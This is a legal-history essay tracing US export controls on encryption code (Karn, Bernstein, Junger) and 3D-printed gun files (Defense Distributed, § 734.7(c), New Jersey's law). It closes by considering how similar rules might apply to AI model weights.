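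In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. Karn had asked him to overturn the decision on the disk as arbitrary, but the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defence articles. Karn argued that this bar protected only the list itself, and that a court could still decide whether a particular disk fit a description on the list. Richey called this reading "strained". He held that telling an exporter whether a product is on the list is part of designating it, and he worried that otherwise every disappointed exporter would sue. Both sides accepted that the bar did not cover constitutional claims, so Karn's case came to depend on those.

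Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code together with its comments, the notes that programmers write for human readers. He doubted that the code alone was protected, describing it in a footnote as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". Karn wanted strict scrutiny because he considered the disk pure speech. He argued that the intermediate scrutiny test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning draft cards, applied only to conduct. Richey held that the level of scrutiny depends on the government's reason for a rule, whatever form the expression takes. He applied the *O'Brien* test because the government wanted to keep encryption from foreign intelligence targets and was not objecting to any idea in the code.

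Karn argued that the control achieved nothing because the algorithms on his disk were either already available abroad or weak enough for the NSA to break. He did not dispute the government's power or the value of intercepting foreign messages. Richey treated this argument as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to review that policy. He added that without the control, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from.

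This is the weakest part of the opinion. Courts often defer to the executive on national security, but the *O'Brien* test requires a rule to further its purpose, and Richey would not examine the best evidence that this rule did not. His point about the number of products would justify controlling almost any software, however common.

Karn also challenged the licensing rules for technical data as a vague prior restraint. Richey held that Karn could not bring this claim, because the State Department had treated his disk as a defence article and had never applied those rules to it. That classification also made the exemption unavailable to Karn.

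Karn's last claim was that controlling the disk and not the book was irrational. Richey needed only a reasonable basis for the distinction, and he found one in Karn's concession that encrypting something with the code in the book takes more time and effort. The difference was modest. The disk saved its user from typing or scanning the code, but the user still had to write some additional instructions and compile the result before it would encrypt anything.

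Karn appealed, and the appeals court in Washington scheduled argument for 10 January 1997. Eleven days before the hearing, the government moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The court sent the case back to the district court without ruling on Richey's reasoning. In 1998 Karn's law firm was still arguing there that the Commerce Department's rules violated the First Amendment (Venable 1998). Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger pursued similar challenges in other courts.

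### The move to the Commerce Department

President Clinton ordered the transfer on 15 November 1996, and it took effect on 30 December. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) acknowledged that many people used encryption to protect their privacy and that the encryption market mattered to American companies.

Exporters gained less than they might have hoped. Many products still needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and the licensing staff moved from the State Department with the work. The Justice Department also joined the committees that reviewed applications. For two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys without individual licences, but only if they committed to building products with "key recovery", which let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the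 user's knowledge.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), the rule that carried out the transfer, kept encryption software moved from the Munitions List subject to the EAR "even when publicly available". The EAR did not cover other published software, so without this exception the transfer would have freed programs such as PGP from export controls. The Bureau also withheld the exclusions for fundamental research and university teaching. These restrictions applied only to software, so a professor could still publish a paper describing an algorithm but needed a licence to post a program that carried it out.

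The Bureau also settled the question that the PGP investigation had left open. Putting encryption software on an internet site that people abroad could reach now counted as an export unless whoever posted it took adequate precautions. For example, the site could check that each requesting computer was in the United States, warn the user about export law and have them acknowledge the warning.

The government said it controlled encryption software because of what the software does. Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) cited the software's "functional capacity" and ordered agencies not to treat it as "technology" under the EAR. His accompanying memorandum extended this to source code, on the ground that people can easily and mechanically turn it into a form computers run. This was close to the State Department's argument in Karn's case that the disk was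 the article itself, not information about it. It was also consistent with Richey's ruling that a rule's purpose decides how strictly a court examines it. The government's reasoning could also apply to model weights.

Clinton also determined that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that courts could not examine foreign availability without exposing classified information. Bernstein's lawyers pointed out in their *Brief for the Appellee* that an American therefore needed a licence to post software that anyone could already download from an Australian site.

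The Bureau kept printed code exempt, adding a note that a printed book "setting forth encryption source code" was not itself subject to the EAR, although the same code on a disk or CD-ROM was. A focus on function does not explain this distinction very well, because a scanner can turn the page back into a file. The brief quotes a reaction from academics: "They think terrorists can't type?" One could defend the distinction by arguing that retyping or scanning at least slows people down, and that a ban on exporting books would be much harder to defend in court. The Bureau saw the problem and was still considering whether to control printed code that scanners could read, and it reserved the option to do so.

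Zimmermann's company used the note in 1997, when it published the source code of PGP version 5 as 6,000 pages in 12 volumes. Each cover carried the Bureau's sentence about printed code, according to the programmer Colin Plumb (1998). The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* described how Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and others bought the books and took them to Norway to scan. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work and finished it at a hacker festival in the Netherlands, according to an account quoted by the blog Financial Cryptography (2008). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology meanwhile offered the program online to Americans, from a page that tried to block foreign downloads. A copy appeared on a Dutch server before the scanning was complete.

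## Bernstein, Junger and the rule change of 2000

Karn's case ended without an appeals court deciding whether the government could license encryption code. Two academics who sued separately won their appeals. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein won in the federal appeals court for the western states in May 1999, and the law professor Peter Junger won in the one for Ohio and its neighbours in April 2000. Between the two decisions, the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for encryption source code that anyone could download. Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months and Junger's came after the rules had changed, although many people remember the courts ending the controls by ruling that code is speech.

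### Snuffle

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method built on a one-way hash function. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed size, and it is one-way if working back from the output to the input is infeasible. Roughly, Snuffle feeds the key and the recent encrypted text into the hash function and uses the result to encrypt the next character. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), the later appeal decision, notes that the program was partly a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, because anyone could turn a one-way hash function into an encryption method, as Snuffle showed. The source code took up less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user supplied one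 and compiled the result.

In June 1992 Bernstein, then a student, asked the State Department whether the rules covered his two C programs, which encrypted and decrypted text, and an academic paper describing the method, which he called Snuffle. In August, according to Patel (1996) in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, the Department ruled that Snuffle was a defence article, describing it as a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm". It added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might escape its control, even though the algorithm alone did not.

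Bernstein could not tell whether the ruling covered his paper. In July 1993 he asked again, this time listing five items separately: the paper, the two programs, and two sets of instructions in English. The Department answered in October that all five were defence articles. According to his lawyers, Cohn and colleagues, officials also told him at one point that he could face prosecution for putting his work in a public library. He had appealed the first ruling in September 1993 but never received an answer.

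Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued in February 1995. Four months later, the State Department wrote that it had only ever meant its ruling to cover the two programs. Until then, it had told him for almost two years that he needed an arms licence to publish his mathematics paper. It now classed the paper as neither technical data nor a defence article, and the English instructions as technical data, which still needed a licence in some circumstances.

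### The district court

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the suit. The government had argued for dismissal under the bar on judicial review that had blocked part of Karn's case the month before. Patel held that the bar did not extend to constitutional claims, so she had to decide only whether Bernstein's claim was "colorable", which means little more than not frivolous.

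The government argued that the source code was conduct, like burning a flag, and that the First Amendment protects conduct only when it conveys a particular message that observers are likely to understand. Patel replied that courts apply this test when there are no written or spoken words, and Snuffle was written. She found no meaningful difference between a high-level computer language and German or French, according to the text of the ruling that Mingo (1996) posted online as *960415.decision (1/1) US Federal Court Rules Crypto is "Speech"*. She also called object code a language. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1996) announced the decision as the first by an American court that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That was accurate, although Patel was deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

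In December 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. She rejected most of Bernstein's other objections, including his claim that the definition of "export" was too vague. Three weeks later the Commerce Department took over the export controls on encryption software, and Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge its rules too.

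Patel, again ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997), struck down those rules the following August on constitutional grounds alone. She rejected Bernstein's argument that the Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials from presidential emergency powers, barred the Commerce Department from controlling encryption software. The amendment made an exception for items controlled under the main export statute of the time, and she read that exception to include items the government added to the control list later.

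Patel sharply criticized the exemption for printed code. The government conceded at the hearing that someone with the right skills could turn a printed program into a working one. She concluded that the rule would mainly hinder the less competent, while the people who most threatened national security would take the extra trouble. She also thought both sides overstated their case, Bernstein's lawyers by treating the consequences of speech as irrelevant and the government's by treating what code does as separable from what it expresses. She added that finding source code to be speech did not free encryption from all regulation.

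She could have blocked the rules nationwide but considered the questions too new for that. Her injunction protected only Bernstein and others who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. About two weeks later she suspended it while the government appealed.

### How the appeals court reached its decision

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the district court's judgment by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion. Bernstein had never applied for a licence, so Fletcher first had to decide whether he could challenge the whole licensing scheme without waiting for a refusal. Under *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about permits for newspaper racks, a person can do so if the scheme gives officials wide discretion and is closely enough connected to expression.

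Officials had discretion to refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, and the rules gave no further guidance. The government promised that officials would not discriminate by content. Fletcher considered the promise irrelevant, because people censor themselves when an official has unlimited power over them, even if the official never abuses it.

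The connection to expression was harder to establish. Fletcher relied on sworn statements from programmers and cryptographers, among them Harold Abelson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Abelson gave the example of a square root, which can be defined as the number that gives X when multiplied by itself. That definition does not tell anyone how to find the number. An ancient method for finding it is to start with a guess, average the guess with X divided by the guess, and repeat with the result. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Abelson wrote the same method as a short program and argued that programming languages exist partly to express this kind of "how to" knowledge precisely. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations or economists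 use graphs. It did not matter that Bernstein could have explained himself in English, just as Adam Smith's ability to write without graphs would not justify government review of economics papers that contain them.

The government replied that it was regulating what the code does, not the ideas in it. Fletcher answered that source code cannot run a computer until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove the protection that expression otherwise has. She observed that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not give the government power to license speech.

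She also rejected a comparison with general laws such as building codes. A city could use a building permit to punish a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but it would rarely get the chance, whereas the encryption rules routinely required officials to review scientific writing. She also found the government's reasons for making the rules irrelevant, because a licensing scheme with a neutral purpose can still let an official suppress speech. The dissenting judge agreed. This is the main legal difference from Karn's case, where the government's purpose determined how strictly the judge examined the rules.

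Having allowed the challenge, Fletcher tested the scheme against *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema operator had shown a film without first submitting it to the state censors, and the Supreme Court set out three safeguards that such a system needs:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
- The censor must be the one to go to court, and must prove there that the speech is unprotected.

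The encryption rules failed the first test because they set no firm deadline for a final decision. Officials had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the Commerce Department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". The rules failed the second test because they excluded judicial review. Supreme Court justices had since disagreed about whether every licensing scheme must pass the third test, but Fletcher did not have to settle that question.

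Courts can also uphold a prior restraint without these safeguards if publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation. The government never argued that publishing Snuffle would do that.

### The limits and the dissent

The holding was much narrower than its reputation, covering only encryption source code as cryptographers use it. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, about which she had no evidence. She also did not decide whether the rules were content-based, which would have determined whether they faced strict or intermediate scrutiny apart from the licensing problem. A new licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a court might therefore have survived at least the objection to licensing.

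The court's relief was broader than its reasoning. The government asked the court to leave the controls on object code, equipment and technology in place. Fletcher accepted that these could be separated in theory, but the regulations defined them together. She refused to rewrite the regulations line by line and upheld Patel's declaration unchanged.

Judge Myron Bright joined her opinion, providing the second vote. In a one-paragraph concurrence, he accepted that source code also controls computers and "in that regard" has no First Amendment protection. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

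Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought this was unusual. He saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and said most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading it. He therefore concluded that exporting it was not conduct "commonly associated with expression", and that Bernstein could not challenge the rules on everyone's behalf. Nelson would have let him argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. He also drew the opposite conclusion from Patel about printed code, reasoning that if the government had wanted to suppress ideas, it would have controlled learned articles as well.

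Fletcher and Nelson disagreed partly because she considered cryptographers, who read and discuss code all the time, while he considered everyone who might download it. Nelson's description of the wider public is plausible, and perhaps obviously right for a finished program. But Bernstein had submitted extensive evidence of expressive use and the government had submitted none to rebut it, so Fletcher had good reason to decide as she did. Snuffle also helped Bernstein's case because it was short, incomplete and written to make a point.

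### Withdrawal, and an ending without a ruling

The government announced that the controls remained in full effect and asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, as lawyers had expected. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned companies not to start exporting and described the decision as essentially the view of one judge. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion.

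The rehearing never took place. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2000, and on 11 April the court sent the case back to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002, arguing that the remaining requirements were still too burdensome. In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the government's lawyer, Coppolino (2002), answered that Bernstein had not shown that his software was still subject to the rules.

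*Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that Coppolino went further at a hearing that October, telling Patel that the government did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the suit in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". The Clearinghouse dates her decision to July and describes it as a ruling on standing, meaning whether Bernstein had suffered an injury that a court could remedy. The news came out in October, when McCullagh (2003) reported that the case had "ended quietly".

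The 1999 opinion therefore binds no court, even in the Ninth Circuit. Other judges can still adopt its reasoning if they find it persuasive, as they can with a law review article. Patel's rulings carry slightly more weight because no higher court reversed them on the merits, but as district court opinions they do not bind other judges either, and the regulations she struck down no longer exist. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls her 1997 decision "the leading case" on encryption and does not mention the appeal or the withdrawal.

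### Junger

Peter Junger taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his course. The Commerce Department told him he could export his textbook in print without a licence but needed one for most of the programs he had submitted. In 1998 District Judge James Gwin ruled against him. In a passage Nelson later quoted in his dissent, Gwin wrote that people overwhelmingly export encryption source code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

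On 4 April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though it is also functional, because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. He observed that most people cannot read a musical score, but musicians still communicate through it.

The code's function does affect how much protection it gets. Martin chose intermediate scrutiny, as Judge Richey had in Karn's case, and held that courts should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's interest. But he required the government to show that the harm it fears is real and that the rule will reduce that harm directly and materially, which is more than Richey had asked. Martin also accepted that national security can outweigh the freedom to publish code, but he found that the evidence so far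 did not settle whether it did in this case.

The Sixth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny as the test and sent the case back to Gwin in the lower court to apply it. Because the rules had changed in January, he would first have to decide whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole. A federal court in *United States v. Elcom* later cited the Sixth Circuit as "applying intermediate scrutiny" to the export rules, but the Sixth Circuit had sent the case back before anyone applied the test. It did decide that computer source code is protected speech, as the title of Fromer (2001) indicates, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*.

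A law could satisfy the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion and fail under *Junger*, or the reverse. If Congress required a licence to publish some kind of code, with precise criteria, a 30-day deadline and a quick appeal to a judge, the law would meet most of Fletcher's objections, but under *Junger* the government would still have to prove that publication causes a real harm. If Congress instead banned publication outright and left officials no discretion, the *Freedman* safeguards would be largely irrelevant, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the government's evidence. Only *Junger* is binding, and only in federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

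### The rule of January 2000 and its later versions

The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 14 January 2000, let anyone post publicly available encryption source code on the internet without a licence or prior review, whatever the key length. The author had to send the Department the web address or a copy of the code by the time of posting. The simplest route covered code whose author did not charge royalties on products that others built with it.

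The rule also barred authors from knowingly sending the code to the embargoed countries of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there. This reversed the 1996 rule, which required websites to take precautions against foreign downloads. In October 2000, the Department extended similar treatment to object code (compiled programs) made from eligible source code and distributed free.

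Requiring a notice instead of a licence removed most of the *Freedman* problem, because authors no longer had to wait for approval. In a letter that January, Bernstein's lawyers still objected that authors had to notify both the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency when they published code electronically, but not when they published it on paper.

At first the code remained under export control but qualified for a licence exception. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the provision to § 742.15(b) of the EAR, which takes publicly available encryption source code out of the regulations once the author has met any notice requirement. Section 734.7(b) keeps published encryption software under control but exempts compiled programs whose source code is public and satisfies § 742.15(b). An open-source messaging app can therefore qualify both as source code and as a compiled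 program. A free app whose developer keeps the source code secret does not qualify for this exemption, though it may qualify under separate provisions for mass-market software.

In March 2021 the Bureau dropped the notice for most of this code. Authors now have to send one only if their code uses "non-standard cryptography", which means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. The definition does not cover methods that are already public, so a student with a new cipher like Snuffle could probably avoid the notice by publishing a paper on the method first.

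### Whether the courts ended the controls

Judges did hold source code to be speech, as the popular account says, but none of their rulings forced the government to lift the controls. Patel ruled this way first, but her injunction covered one program and was in force for about two weeks. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with her, but the court withdrew their decision a few months later, before it took effect. The Sixth Circuit's holding, which still stands, came almost three months after the new rule.

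Commercial pressure explains much of the wider change. Software companies had wanted looser controls for years, and the move to the Commerce Department had not given them what they hoped for. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the restrictions. On 16 September 1999, while the Ninth Circuit was still considering whether to rehear *Bernstein*, the White House announced that companies would soon be able to export products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single technical review. Companies selling browsers or banking software cared far more about this than about the right to post source code for free.

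The controls were also becoming less effective each year. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. But foreign availability alone cannot explain the timing of the rule change, because strong encryption was already easy to find abroad in 1996, when President Clinton ordered the controls to continue. The rules probably changed when they did because the controls were costing American companies more by 1999, as foreign customers could increasingly buy elsewhere.

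The lawsuits better explain the special treatment of public source code. Exporters of commercial products had less to gain from it, although companies working with open-source software did benefit. It clearly helped the government legally, because it gave Bernstein and Junger most of what they had asked for just before a larger panel was due to consider whether the old rules were constitutional. Both appeals courts then sent their cases back. No one has published an official admission that this was the purpose, and the government might have freed source code anyway once it had decided to free finished products. Still, the provision matches the weak point in the government's case closely enough that litigation very likely shaped it.

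Because the change came through a regulation, it is also easier to undo than a constitutional ruling would have been. The Commerce Department could bring back the notice requirement, or even the licence requirement, by amending § 742.15(b). A developer who sued could rely on *Junger* in four states, but would have to argue the case almost from scratch elsewhere in the country.

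## 3D-printed gun files and the removal of an exemption

In 2020 the Commerce Department stopped exempting published files that direct a machine to make a gun, the second kind of published file to lose the exemption. The change followed a long dispute over Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that wants anyone to be able to make a firearm at home. The dispute began under the State Department's rules, which treat first publication more strictly than Commerce's do.

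### The Liberator

From late 2012, Defense Distributed posted free files for 3D-printing several gun parts and the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. On 8 May 2013, the State Department wrote that the organisation might have released technical data without authorisation, and told it to take the files down and apply for a ruling on whether they were controlled. The Department reasoned that posting the files where foreigners could download them was an export that needed prior approval (Davis, 2016, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*). Defense Distributed complied, but the Department took almost two years to answer and then refused to exempt most of the files.

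Defense Distributed also sold the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that can finish the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. The lower receiver is the part that federal law treats as the firearm, and it normally carries the serial number. The State Department restricted exports of the files the machine uses to cut the receiver, but not of the machine or its manual. Americans could still lawfully share all the files with one another.

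### An injunction refused

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015. They argued that the approval requirement was a prior restraint and asked for a preliminary injunction so they could publish while the case went on. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused the injunction by two votes to one.

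Judge Eugene Davis reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the plaintiffs of their speech rights temporarily, while files posted under a wrongly granted one would stay on foreign websites "essentially forever". The plaintiffs replied that the 2013 files were already on foreign websites. Davis answered that an injunction would also let them post files they had not yet released, including those for the Ghost Gunner. He did not decide whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export.

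Davis's point about permanence is sound but applies to almost any publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the newspapers could not have recalled them after publication. The argument therefore depends on good evidence that the harm would be serious, and Davis mostly took the government's word for that.

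Judge Edith Jones, dissenting from Davis's opinion, would have reached the speech claim and ruled for the plaintiffs. She thought "export" ordinarily meant shipping goods to another country, and called it absurd to leave the internet out of the "public domain". She also considered the control content-based, because the State Department had no interest in design files for jewellery or kitchen supplies. She concluded that it had to pass strict scrutiny and failed, because it could also cover hobbyists and journalists who write about guns online. She also noted that the Department claimed to allow people to share the same data at American conferences and in libraries, which foreigners can visit too.

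The government argued that the files were functional because they let people make a gun "at the push of a button". Jones replied that a design file does nothing by itself. The user needs other software, a printer and materials, and has to treat some of the Liberator's parts with acetone before they work. She concluded that such files differ from blueprints only in degree. That is fair for the Liberator but less so for the Ghost Gunner files, which contain the coordinates that direct the drill.

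### The settlement and the transfer to Commerce

In April 2018 the State Department asked the trial court to dismiss the suit, arguing that printed guns posed unique threats to world peace. It settled later that month. It agreed to take the files off the Munitions List temporarily and to authorise their publication by letter, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). Eight states and the District of Columbia sued. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the change at the end of July 2018 and ruled it unlawful in November 2019.

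Meanwhile the two departments were planning to move most non-military firearms, and the files for making them, to the Commerce Department's list. As first proposed in May 2018, the move would have ended all export controls on the files once someone posted them online. Many commenters objected. In the final rule of January 2020, the Commerce Department added § 734.7(c), which excludes gun files from the exemption for published information.

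Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day. In March 2020 another judge in Seattle blocked the transfer of the files, largely because the public had no chance to comment on the exception. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2021, again by two votes to one. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), Judge Ryan Nelson held that the bar on judicial review that had blocked part of Karn's case also covers removals from the Munitions List. Congress had also exempted the Commerce Department's export rules from the Administrative Procedure Act. The dissenting judge thought the bar on judicial review covered only additions to the list.

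The court therefore never considered whether § 734.7(c) was a good rule or a lawful restriction on speech. If the Commerce Department made a similar exception for model weights, then under the court's reasoning opponents could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge missing notice or poor reasons, and would have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

The ruling took effect on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021). From that day, anyone posting the files needed a licence from the Commerce Department instead of the State Department's approval. Some press reports gave the impression that the files were now free of controls, and the Los Angeles Times headline *U.S. court says ‘ghost gun’ plans can be posted online* (2021) was only partly right. Gun-control advocates still preferred the older system. In *Urgent State Department Action to Prevent Publication of 3D-Printed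 Firearms Files* (2021), Everytown had urged the State Department to put the files back on the Munitions List before the ruling took effect.

### What § 734.7(c) covers

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, a file stays under export control despite publication if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, under one of four entries on the Commerce Control List.
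- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format, "such as AMF or G-code".
- It is ready for insertion into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment that uses it to produce the frame, the receiver or the complete firearm.

The first condition excludes most gun parts. Of the files Defense Distributed posted before the 2013 letter, the exception would cover the Liberator and the receivers but not the trigger guard or the rifle magazine. Fully automatic weapons remain on the Munitions List and under the State Department's rules.

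The rule names two formats that machines use directly: AMF, which describes a solid object for a 3D printer, and G-code, which lists movements for a machine to carry out. Designers usually work in other formats, and people often share printable objects as .stl files, which describe a shape but need another program to turn them into instructions for a particular printer. The words "ready for insertion" seem to exclude those files. However, International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) reports that the Commerce Department's guidance covers any file that software can process into executable code capable of producing the gun. This reading closes an obvious gap but stretches the text, and a court might not accept it in a prosecution.

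The guidance also ruled out licence exceptions and applied the control to files posted before 26 May 2021, so a website needed a licence even to leave those files up.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) leaves printed information uncontrolled. The agency explained that libraries already held books on making firearms and that it did not want to regulate them. It saw the danger in easy, untraceable distribution over the internet. Americans may also discuss the files and mail them to one another, provided no foreign person receives them. The 1996 encryption rule also exempted books, but the 2020 rule is more consistent because it targets online posting, whereas the 1996 rule treated a disk as more dangerous than a page.

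### The government's reasons

The Bureau conceded that printed guns have little military value, and the State Department had already decided that the files no longer belonged on the Munitions List. The case for control rested on other security and foreign policy interests. Unrestricted files could help terrorists and traffickers get untraceable guns and undercut American efforts to help other countries control firearms.

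The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that limiting distribution of the files does not violate the First Amendment because they can cause a machine to turn raw material into a gun, which makes them "functional in nature". It also cited the rule's narrow wording as a further safeguard for speech. The narrow wording is the better argument, because Bernstein's and Junger's cases had shown that a file's function does not automatically deprive it of protection. The rule leaves books, discussion and most design work alone, so it restricts much less speech than the State Department's approach did.

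### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

The fullest recent ruling on whether gun files are speech concerns a state law. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action if it published its files for the state's residents. The company removed the files from its website and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm or a component. The law covers every means of distribution to anyone in the state except registered or licensed manufacturers. Unlike the federal rule, it also covers magazines and small parts.

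Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the law, and courts in Texas and New Jersey spent years disagreeing about which of them should hear the case. A New Jersey judge dismissed it in 2023, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that a court may not assume it does. The person claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas, and purely functional code is not covered.

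A court applying this test looks at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it conveys. Source code that a programmer sends a colleague to explain a method would probably satisfy the test, but a file that someone sends to a 3D printer to make a part probably would not.

Krause considered three earlier decisions that lawyers cite to argue that code is speech. She found the withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's case useful because it relied on evidence of how cryptographers used code. She rejected the comparison in Junger's case between source code and a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use. The third decision, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), concerned a website that posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, held that a programmer's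 commands to a computer are never protected speech, while code that one programmer sends another generally is. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the ban was aimed at what the program could do.

The plaintiffs also argued that their files were protected simply because they contained information. Krause answered that courts have treated aeronautical charts as technical tools outside the First Amendment, even though charts contain information. She also borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued that nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank, even if doing so is the most instructive way to teach someone how.

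The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because the complaint did not explain which files the statute restricted or how people used them. The plaintiffs listed many kinds of file, including plain-text notes about gun laws that the statute obviously does not cover, and claimed that every one had expressive value "in the abstract". The trial judge had offered them a chance to add the missing facts, but they declined.

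Krause also rejected their claim that "may be used" was too vague. She held that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it can. A legislature can therefore define a forbidden file by what it can do, even if the file has other uses.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. That is true compared with having no Third Circuit ruling. But the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger* protects source code without requiring each publisher to prove an expressive use, so a publisher would still rather sue in that circuit, which includes Ohio, than in the Third, which includes New Jersey.

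In August 2026, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The Court then ordered New Jersey to respond, as Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. Such an order shows some interest in a case but does not mean the Court will hear it.

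### The copies, and what carries over to weights

People had downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times, according to Jones's dissent, and the files were still on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, in 2016. By then other designers had released files for printable handguns that fire six or eight shots. AmmoLand's *DEFCAD Makes 3D Gun Files Public as 9th Circuit Kills Injunction* (2021) reported a further release on Defense Distributed's file site before the Commerce Department's control took effect.

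The rules have nevertheless affected Defense Distributed, the publisher that officials can identify. According to Krause, it now screens visitors to its website and sends the files over encrypted connections. It excludes everyone outside the United States, and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. Jones had called this kind of screening ludicrous because people can lie about who they are online. The screening probably stops casual foreign users, but not anyone willing to lie or look for a copy elsewhere.

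Section 734.7(c) would be a useful template for a government that wanted to control some published weights. The Commerce Department removed a narrow class of files from the exemption with one paragraph and left the rest intact. A similar paragraph could cover weights that are posted online, ready to run and above a capability threshold, while keeping papers about the model exempt. A rule based on function also suits weights because, like G-code, they function once someone loads them into the right equipment.

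The threshold would be much harder to write for model weights than for gun files. A receiver file is used to make a receiver, and an expert can confirm this by examining or printing it. A model has thousands of uses, most of them harmless, and a control on its weights would block them all. Its dangerous abilities show up only in testing, and users may add new ones by fine-tuning it after release. New Jersey's "may be used" standard is clear enough for gun files, but it could cover almost any capable model if it were applied to weights.

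Because copies survive a removal order, a control on weights would have to apply before the first release. This may be more practical for the most advanced models than it was for gun files. A hobbyist with a computer can design a new printable pistol, but training a leading model takes so much computing power that only a few developers can do it, and a government can usually identify them.

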